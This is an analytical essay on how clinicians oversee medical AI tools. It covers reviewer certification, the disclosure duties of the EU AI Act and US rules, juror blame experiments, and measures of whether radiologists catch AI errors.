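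The framework lists 1,918 conditions, 7 phases, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 roles, which makes about 800 million clinical combinations. Multiplying by the 84 ways the AI can take part gives about 67 billion. Many of these make no clinical sense, but nobody could test even a small fraction of the rest.

Research cited by Safavi-Naini and colleagues suggests that an AI's success in one combination is better evidence of success in another than they conclude. They call it only "minimal evidence", which would make licensing hopeless if literally true, but counting combinations does not show how similar an AI's performance is across them. In the research they cite, fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance on outside data, but the average drop in a standard accuracy measure was 8%. A model that loses 8% has kept most of its ability, so its original score was informative,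 though too high. A board could group settings where performance had proved similar and test separately only where it hadn't. For the head CT tool, blurred scans may need their own entry, while two emergency departments with the same scanner probably do not.

Levels of autonomy are a coarser way to describe a scope. The car industry's six levels of automation tell a driver whether to keep supervising or only to be ready to take over. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, adapts the idea:

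| Level | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing by itself | Keeps full control |
| 1 | Points out findings or helps with records | Supervises throughout |
| 2 | Makes recommendations | Approves or rejects each one |
| 3 | Carries out a set task after the clinician starts it | Monitors and can interrupt |
| 4 | Plans and runs several steps within tested limits | Checks at set points and handles exceptions |
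| 5 | Runs a tightly restricted service from start to finish | Reviews afterwards |

Each level applies to a function, not to a whole product. The CT tool would be at level 1 when it highlights a suspect region and at level 2 when it gives a probability of bleeding. Shujaat sees level 3 as the turning point, because the AI starts to act and the main danger becomes that its supervisor stops paying attention. The framework is a conceptual proposal and has not been empirically validated.

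A level defines the reviewer's job but doesn't indicate how often the AI is wrong. One level 2 tool might be right in 70% of cases and another in 99%. The reviewer has to approve every recommendation from both, but she should check the first tool's recommendations much more closely.

Utah may soon write a simpler version into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state published on 24 November. An assistive system can take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, a directive system can act before a provider reviews the action if it follows an approved protocol, and an autonomous system works without "meaningful review". The draft defines meaningful review as a provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and it lists five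 things that do not count. Under this definition, a company could not call a system assistive merely because a doctor's name appears on the result, but a doctor could review each output and still be poor at finding errors.

### Certifying the reviewer

All these schemes assume that professional credentials are still meaningful. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that they are losing their purpose. Licences exist because competent judgment was scarce and outsiders could not easily recognise it. AI now produces competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. The law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe and a licensed attorney to appear in court, but an AI may have drafted the diagnosis or the contract review. The signature may no longer show that a qualified person thought the matter through, only that one approved the result.

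This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on signatures, but it doesn't make expertise worthless. Some "competent-looking" judgments are plausible mistakes, and somebody has to distinguish them from sound ones. Lovén agrees that verification becomes scarce when judgment is plentiful. A licence also identifies who has to answer for a decision, and an AI cannot take on that responsibility. The argument therefore better supports changing what credentials certify than abandoning them. Lovén suggests narrower credentials for particular kinds of AI-assisted work, strict liability for whoever signs an AI's output, or audits of the whole process.

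Other fields already have versions of these:

- Aviation separates the pilot's certificate from the type rating. The certificate shows that someone can fly, while the rating shows that they have trained and passed a test on a particular model of aircraft. An airline can tell from it whose training covered that aircraft's systems and emergencies.
- Banks and brokers that publish investment research have to audit how they produce it under European market rules. An audit of this kind can show a client that the firm followed a controlled process, but not that a particular recommendation is right.
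- In law, admission to practise tells a court who is responsible for a document. It does not tell the judge whether an AI drafted it or how carefully the lawyer checked it.

The type rating is the closest model for a reviewer's certificate. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgical society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar scheme that would certify clinicians for specific AI tools. Surgeons learn a new instrument mostly by practising with it, but with AI, they argue, surgeons most need training on the tool's known failures, limits and proper uses, including when to override it. One of their examples is a system that identifies surgical events with 98% accuracy but misses bleeding hidden by smoke. A surgeon who knew this could watch the field more closely whenever there was smoke, much as the radiologist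 can reread blurred scans.

They also see a legal advantage. Patients could ask whether their surgeon held the certificate, and a surgeon who failed to get one, or to disclose not having one, might breach informed consent. But even a certified clinician can use a tool on the wrong patients. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a clinician applying a system trained on Crohn's disease to a patient with ulcerative colitis, a closely related condition. They want developers to make the software refuse such cases. Where that is possible, it is more dependable than expecting the clinician to remember the tool's limits.

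Mozannar and colleagues found that training people on an AI's mistakes helped them in a traffic-light task but not with exam questions, so a certificate for attending a course would be worth little. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* lists skills that an examiner could test instead, including recognising cases unlike those the AI was built for, interpreting its uncertainty and spotting implausible outputs. The review compares learning these skills to learning to use ultrasound safely, and argues that hospitals share the duty to provide the training.

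Nica and colleagues outline an examination that would test some of this directly. Candidates would work through a clinical problem alone, then see an AI's recommendation for it that contains a clinically significant error. Examiners would score whether they recognised the error, justified their own plan and revised the decision appropriately. But if every recommendation contains an error, as described, a candidate who distrusts all AI will pass easily, even though the same habit would lead them to reject many correct recommendations at work. The examination would also need to include correct recommendations, without letting candidates guess how many.

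A pilot's type rating lasts because an aircraft's behaviour changes little from year to year. A reviewer's certificate for an AI tool would go out of date with the first update that changed where the tool makes errors. The certificate would therefore have to name a version, and the developer would have to tell certified reviewers what had changed.

The case for certifying reviewers here rests on argument rather than measured results. Nica and colleagues say that their examination would need rigorous evaluation before anyone used it for high-stakes decisions, and Hashimoto and colleagues do not compare certified and uncertified surgeons. A hospital could make that kind of comparison by assigning half of its radiologists to certification and the other half to the same number of hours on ordinary cases, then giving both groups the same AI readings. It could also test the effect of an AI's licence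 by telling some radiologists only that the model is licensed and telling others its approved scope and known faults. If a licence works like the accuracy figures in the speed-dating experiments, the radiologists told only about the licence would accept more of the model's readings, including the wrong ones.

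## What law and product documents must tell the reviewer

A test result usually reaches the radiologist in two steps. The manufacturer tests the CT tool and describes the results in documents for the hospital, and the hospital decides what to pass on to its staff. Useful facts can be lost at either step. The manufacturer may report the tool's average accuracy but not its accuracy on blurred scans, or the hospital may file both figures with the purchase contract without passing them on to the radiologist.

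### What a manufacturer must tell a hospital

The EU AI Act has rules for both steps, but it is much more specific about what manufacturers must tell hospitals than about what hospitals must tell radiologists. Its main duties cover high-risk AI systems, which include recruitment software and most medical AI. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical AI is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of AI devices. The CT tool would almost certainly need such an assessment.

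These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as the CT tool. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives a European committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply.

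The rules for medical AI could change again before 2028. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would limit how far the Act applies to medical devices. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, was still warning against an exemption (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the manufacturer to supply instructions for use with the system. The table compares what those instructions must contain with the six kinds of fact a hospital could give its radiologists.

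| Kind of fact | What the instructions must contain |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The accuracy level and metrics from testing, and the accuracy to expect |
| Accuracy by type of case | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy; "when appropriate", performance on specific groups of people |
| Confidence on this case | No duty to display it; "where applicable", information that helps users interpret the output |
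| Accuracy compared with the reviewer's own | Nothing |
| Test conditions and date | "When appropriate", relevant information about the test data; no explicit mention of a date |
| Who did the testing | Nothing explicit |

The requirement to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy is probably the most useful one for a radiologist, because it should cover blur. A manufacturer has to list foreseeable problems as well as known ones, so it could not safely omit blur just because it had never tested blurred images. But Article 13 does not explicitly require the manufacturer to state how far accuracy falls. A radiologist who read only that "results may be less accurate on blurred images" would not know whether to expect 85% accuracy or 70%.

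Article 15 requires the manufacturer to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the same instructions. Accuracy must be "appropriate", but the article sets no minimum and does not specify which metrics to use. A manufacturer could therefore declare sensitivity and specificity and leave the hospital to calculate how often a "no bleeding" result would be wrong among its own patients. The Commission is supposed to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, and the coming standards may be more specific.

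The instructions must also describe any changes to the system and its performance that the manufacturer had already planned at the time of the system's first legal assessment. They do not have to list the kinds of scan that an update makes the system more likely to misread.

### What the hospital must pass on

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The manufacturer has to supply it in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

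- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A radiologist who did not know that the tool performs poorly on blurred images would not understand its relevant limitations. The manufacturer usually deals with the hospital rather than with her, so it cannot make sure that she knows.

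Under Article 26, her employer, the hospital, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. However, Article 26 does not explicitly require the hospital to show the radiologist the instructions or the accuracy figures. A regulator could argue that someone who has never seen them lacks the necessary training, but the article leaves the hospital free to organise oversight in its own way.

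Some organisations appear to read the duty very loosely. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. The chart identifies the reviewer but doesn't show what she knows about the AI.

A separate duty on AI literacy already requires manufacturers and organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. A hospital might try to meet this duty with a general course on AI, which could teach the radiologist how neural networks learn but not that her own tool misreads blurred scans.

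Radiology societies from the US, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand ask for more. Their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), calls for testing an AI on the patients it will serve before routine use and monitoring its accuracy afterwards. The societies also consider it essential to teach radiologists the limits and risks of AI models. A hospital that followed this advice would have its own figures to give its staff, instead of relying on the manufacturer's.

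Employers can also withhold guidance on how to use the information. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

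### Why awareness of automation bias is not enough

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias is enough, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly. Two of the experiments described earlier support this doubt. Most people who learned that an AI was overconfident recognised the problem but made no better decisions, and clinicians who knew a system was unreliable still followed its wrong advice on chest X-rays. A radiologist who knows that people tend to trust machines too much may still not know which readings to distrust.

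Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act assigns the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The manufacturer must enable awareness of the bias, but the employer controls some of the causes. A manufacturer can change how its tool displays a result, but it cannot shorten the radiologist's list of forty waiting scans or stop her manager from complaining about overrides.

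The duty would also be hard to enforce. Suppose an authority suspects that a recruiter accepted an AI's rejection of a good candidate because of automation bias. It would have to show that the recruiter would otherwise have decided differently, and that the candidate was good, which nobody may ever find out. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the coming standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. This could help if the standards turned the research into concrete requirements, such as testing whether a warning changes reviewers' decisions.

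The EDPS paper on human oversight takes a broader view. It lists twelve mistaken assumptions, in three groups:

- **Technology:** automated systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected, and will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **Interaction between people and systems:** automation does not influence human judgment; a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system; that person has the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; the person has suitable means of overriding the system; transparency and explanations improve oversight; and oversight can help address the system's shortcomings.
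- **People's behaviour:** overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

These assumptions are sometimes true. In some of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people with AI advice beat the AI. But it is a mistake to design a safeguard that works only if the assumptions are true. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Where people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants organisations to treat it as if it made the decisions by itself.

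The paper also calls for safeguards that prevent systems from operating beyond their limits, similar to those Hashimoto and colleagues propose for surgical AI. The CT tool could send a badly blurred scan to the radiologist without a result, so that she would not have to resist a wrong reading on her screen. This would work only for limits the software can detect, so she would still need to know about the others.

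### American rules on performance information

In the US, the rules depend on what the software does and who supplies it. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support (software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients) from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software does not analyse medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so the CT tool cannot qualify. Software that suggests drug doses from a patient's records might qualify.

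To be exempt, the software must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA issued its current guidance on this law, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

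This gives developers a good reason to explain their software, because a clear enough explanation may spare them a device review. It also means a clinician's check replaces some of the regulator's. The clinician's check may be a poor replacement, since a doctor can follow the reasoning behind a suggested dose without knowing how often such suggestions are wrong.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the kind of support that the exemption covers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers urgency under the condition about independent review, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to examine the basis for a recommendation. This placement is more sensible, since an explanation doesn't help a clinician who has no time to read it.

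A different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that stores patients' records. In January 2025, ONC began requiring this software to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplied, such as one that warns of sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining it. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of American hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

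The duty is about to end because ONC finalised a rule on 26 October 2026 that removes it. ONC cut 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final version still eliminates the source attributes. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027. Developers may still publish the information, and hospitals may still ask for it in their contracts.

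### What a model card leaves out

ONC calls the source attributes an AI "model card", a common name for a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposed rule.

The comparison also shows the card's main weakness. A nutrition label is useful because every packet of the same cereal is nearly identical. An AI's outputs are not equally reliable, and the card is the same for all of them. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for a patient who has just had surgery. The card might give the tool's sensitivity and specificity in tests, but the doctor would also want to know:

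- how many of the alerts on this ward turn out to be false;
- whether the tool often mistakes the normal effects of surgery for sepsis;
- how close this patient's score was to the cut-off;
- whether the card describes the version and settings now in use.

A very good card might contain the answer to the question about surgery under known limits. The hospital would have to calculate the false alarm rate from its own records, and the software would have to show the score beside the alert.

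Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited two reasons for proposing to remove the cards, a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The experiments on accuracy figures give the first reason some support, since a fixed figure did little to help people find errors. But ONC published its proposal in December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, which left little time to demonstrate the cards' utility.

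A doctor responding to an alert is unlikely to read the card's 31 items, so she may lose little without it. But the hospital's AI committee could have used the card to decide whether to buy the tool, which patients to test it on and what warnings to give staff. A card showing that the developer validated the tool only on medical patients, for example, gives the committee a reason to check it on surgical wards. Without the card, a hospital has to get this information from the developer, and a small hospital may have little power to insist.

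### Error rates and blame

An AI's error rate can also affect how jurors judge a radiologist who makes a mistake. Michael Bernstein, who led the proposal to show radiologists false discovery and false omission rates, tested the effect of such rates in a 2025 experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality in a patient who died after delayed treatment.

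Some participants read about a radiologist who worked without AI. Others read that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or that it had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Some of those who read about an AI also learned its error rate, which was the false omission rate if it had found nothing and the false discovery rate if it had flagged the scan. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
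|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, with its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and always correct, and that error rates make them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation does not fully account for the drop from 50% to 33%, because the radiologist in that version had agreed with the AI. Perhaps participants who learned that the AI rarely missed a bleed concluded that this one must have been hard to see.

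The false discovery rate would give jurors context they need. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, the tool raised 11 false alarms for every ill patient it found. A radiologist is right to dismiss the false alarms, but a jury hears only about the real one she dismissed by mistake. Without the rate, jurors may assume that the AI's alarm was strong evidence of a bleed.

A radiologist who expects to be blamed in this way has a reason to accept alarms she believes are false. Grayson Baird, who worked on the research, says that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. Legal risk can therefore lead even a radiologist who knows exactly how often the tool is wrong to rely on it too much. The error rate may be as useful in court as it is to the radiologist reading the scan.

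Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study that some of the same researchers published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In it, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, compared with 53% if she read it twice.

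The experiment is weaker support than it looks for having radiologists read scans before they see the AI's answer. The two versions differed in the number of readings as well as the order, so the experiment cannot show whether participants cared about the radiologist's independent first opinion or just the extra effort. It also didn't test whether reading twice catches more bleeds. If a hospital adopted the practice only to protect itself in court, its radiologists might hurry through the second reading, which could satisfy a jury without correcting any errors.

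Both experiments used short hypothetical cases, and a real trial would include expert witnesses and arguments from both sides. But most malpractice claims settle before trial, so jurors' likely reactions may matter mainly because lawyers try to predict them.

Neither experiment tested the kind of disclosure that would help the radiologist most, such as a warning that the tool misses bleeds on blurred scans. If her hospital had given her that warning and she approved a "no bleeding" reading of a blurred scan without looking closely, jurors might blame her more because of it. That could be fair if she had time to reread the scan. But if the hospital had given her an hour to review forty scans, the warning might protect the hospital more than the patient. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force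 of a crash. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame.

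## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists catch the CT tool's mistakes might start by counting how often they override it, since the software can log every rejected reading. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) suggests studying override rates as a possible safety indicator, but says they would need to be validated first.

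The difficulty is that an override can correct a mistake or create one. Suppose two radiologists each review 1,000 readings from a tool that is right 90% of the time, and each overrides 100 of them:

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings corrected | 80 | 20 |
| Right readings spoiled | 20 | 80 |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 160 |
| Final accuracy | 96% | 84% |

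The second radiologist spots the tool's errors better than chance, but not well enough to justify 100 overrides, so patients would be better off without his review. If he had picked the 100 readings to override at random, he would have corrected about 10 and spoiled 90.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they judge when to rely on it. For a given AI accuracy and override rate, they calculate the lowest and highest accuracy a reviewer could reach. With a 90% accurate AI and a 10% override rate, the range is 80% to 100%. They score reliance from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, which gives the first radiologist 0.8 and the second 0.2. As long as a reviewer overrides no more often than the AI errs, this score is the share of overrides that are right.

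By the same arithmetic, a high enough override rate proves that review is failing. A reviewer who overrides more than twice as often as the AI errs must spoil more answers than they correct. The limit is 20% of readings for the 90% accurate tool and 6% for a 97% accurate one. Below the limit, the override rate alone is not enough to tell whether the reviewer is helping.

Final accuracy can be just as misleading. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on 70 cases in 100. One group of reviewers follows it on only 30 cases, all of which it got right, and overrides it on the other 70. Another group follows it on 90 cases and overrides 10 right answers. Both groups are 60% accurate, but the first catches all 30 of the AI's errors and the second catches none. A hospital therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs its reviewers correct and the share of right outputs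 they change to wrong ones.

Both counts require someone to establish the right answers. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, for example, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances on X-rays of children with brittle bones, and they were right in 76 (88%). That is a good record, but it leaves out every AI error that most of the radiologists accepted.

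### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

Scoring each decision by its outcome can be unfair to the reviewer. If the tool is right on 95% of sharp scans, a radiologist who follows it on a sharp scan has made a sensible choice, even if the reading turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, but doesn't know the correct answer.

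One approach measures reliance as how often a reviewer adopts the AI's answer when her own judgment differs from it. It then divides her performance shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI tool on 100 sharp scans and 100 blurred ones. The tool is right on 90 of the sharp scans but only 30 of the blurred ones. She accepts its reading on 80 sharp scans and 60 blurred ones, and within each type she cannot tell its right readings from its wrong ones.

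| How she could decide | Times she follows the tool | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 200 | 120 |
| Follow it on sharp scans only (ideal) | 100 | 160 |
| Follow it 140 times, on the best cases for it | 140 | 144 |
| What she actually does | 140 | 120 |

She made 120 right decisions, the same number as if she had always followed the tool, but she could have made 160. Her reliance loss is 16 decisions (160 minus 144) and her discrimination loss is 24 (144 minus 120). Guo and colleagues express these losses as shares of the possible gain, which is 40 decisions here, so her losses are 40% and 60%.

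She could not recover the 16 decisions just by following the tool less. If she followed it on 20 fewer scans of each type, she would reach the ideal rate of 100 but make only 112 right decisions, because she would reject so many good readings of sharp scans. A warning about blur could reduce both losses, because she would know which readings to reject.

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

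In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw heatmaps explaining its answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. That would be surprising, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review. The people who saw it also accepted the AI's answers most often, and someone who nearly always follows an AI has few chances to reject it in the wrong cases. Their discrimination loss may therefore have been smaller even if their judgment was no better.

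This method would be harder for a hospital to use than a count of corrected and spoiled readings, because it also requires the radiologist's answer to each case before she sees the tool's. If the tool's reading appears as soon as she opens the scan, she never records that answer.

### Radiologists who received wrong AI results

Researchers can test what reviewers do with wrong outputs by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among right answers. The EDPS cites one such experiment, reported by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a category on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion from what they thought was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*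 (2023).

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The 60-point drop in accuracy among inexperienced readers probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have made them more accurate than they would have been alone.

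According to Sánchez, the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, and the ten correct ones at the start served to make it credible. Neither Sánchez nor the study's abstract mentions the radiologists being told how accurate the AI was. An AI that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later mammograms, has only about a 3% chance of starting with ten right answers, so the radiologists had good reason to expect better. The experiment shows how they responded to bad advice after a misleadingly good start. It did not test whether they would have done better if warned that 30% of the later suggestions would be wrong, or if shown the AI's confidence, as Dratsch recommends.

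Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also measured how radiologists performed alone. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions the radiologists saw invented AI results, which labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The researchers varied whether the radiologists were told the AI's results would stay on file, and whether a box marked the suspicious region on X-rays labeled abnormal.

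| Session | Missed cancers that the AI had called normal | Unnecessary follow-up for patients the AI had wrongly called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists accepted fewer false alarms when they thought the hospital would delete the AI's result, which would make sense if they feared having a record of contradicting the AI. They also seemed to miss fewer cancers, but that could be chance. Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, perhaps because the boxes saved effort that they could spend on the unmarked images. But that session always came last, so practice with the same X-rays may also have helped. The percentages for missed cancers are based on only 20 readings per session.

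The researchers truthfully told the radiologists before every session with AI that it had scored above 0.85 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Knowing this did not stop them from following wrong results. Because they heard the same thing each time, the experiment can't show whether the score made them more or less deferential. The score was also hard to apply, since nobody could have worked out from it that about 10% of the AI's "normal" results and 16% of its "abnormal" ones were wrong.

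*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial tool's own mistakes. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without the tool. The tool raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. At the wrongly marked places, inexperienced readers were sure there was no aneurysm 63% of the time without the tool and 23% of the time with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, which could be chance, and for very experienced readers it was 63% both with and without the tool.

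The inexperienced readers also benefited most from the tool. They found every aneurysm with it and 69% without it, an improvement that a test made up only of false alarms would not have shown.

Kim and colleagues introduced the tool with five cases it had got right, partly to build trust, and do not report giving readers an accuracy figure. Many readers assumed that commercial software must be tuned to catch nearly every aneurysm, and worried little about any it might miss. The study did not test that assumption, because all the errors planted in it were false alarms. The researchers estimate that if 2% of patients had an aneurysm, only about one in nine of such a tool's findings would be real. Telling inexperienced readers that figure might make them defer less to the tool, but the study could not show this because all nine readers had the same introduction.

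An AI's missed findings may be more dangerous than its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers' median sensitivity on cancers missed by a commercial tool fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On the tool's false alarms, they did better with it than without. The display gave every mark a suspicion score, and in one published example the three false marks scored only 35%, 35% and 10%. Low scores may have reassured readers that a worrying spot was harmless. A cancer the tool has missed has no mark or score to prompt a second look.

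### When radiologists corrected the AI more than a colleague

Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They saw a first reader's marks, and that reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. For a random half of the cases, they also learned whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist.

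After controlling for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first as when a person did. Second readers were better at removing the AI's false alarms than a person's. But the AI raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was still lower when it read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

The researchers also published the counts that an override rate leaves out. In 1,760 second readings, the radiologists changed 281 first opinions, correcting 213 errors and spoiling 68 right answers. That is an override rate of 16%, with about three quarters of the overrides right. (Some of the paper's percentages do not match these counts, so small differences deserve little weight.)

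Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found, and the AI was the first reader in all 13 cases. Their suspicion of the AI therefore led them to reject some correct findings as well as false alarms.

These radiologists knew more about their AI than those in the other studies. Each had read a one-page summary of its performance and common failures and had practised on ten cases. This may explain why they corrected it so often, but the study can't show the summary's effect because everyone received it.

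The study randomised whether second readers knew the first reader's identity. They corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew it and 13.6% when they did not. The abstract describes this as the effect of learning that the first reader was AI, but the results section describes it as the effect of learning the first reader's identity, whether AI or human. The result is encouraging for disclosing an AI's limitations, because a reader who knows that a mark came from the AI can apply what the summary said about its faults. However, a general distrust of AI could also explain the higher correction rate.

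Other research suggests that people treat bad advice from an AI and from a human expert alike. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally, whichever source they thought it came from.

### Checklists and experiments

Inspectors will have to decide what counts as evidence that reviewers meet the EU's oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an inspector would ask whether the reviewer has received adequate training, has heard about automation bias and has a working stop button. In an experiment, reviewers would oversee the system for a set time while testers counted how many bad outputs the reviewers noticed and corrected.

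A checklist is easy to complete, but a hospital could pass it without catching a single error. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked on six written cases. Those who received deliberately wrong AI advice on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. All of these doctors would have met a checklist requirement for training. The trial shows that the training wasn't enough, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the training helped.

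Experiments measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they need people who know how to run them, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after the AI or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers are unclear. This approach would miss a hospital with a perfect checklist but inattentive reviewers. Inspectors could avoid this by running seeded tests at a random sample of hospitals, including some with perfect checklists.

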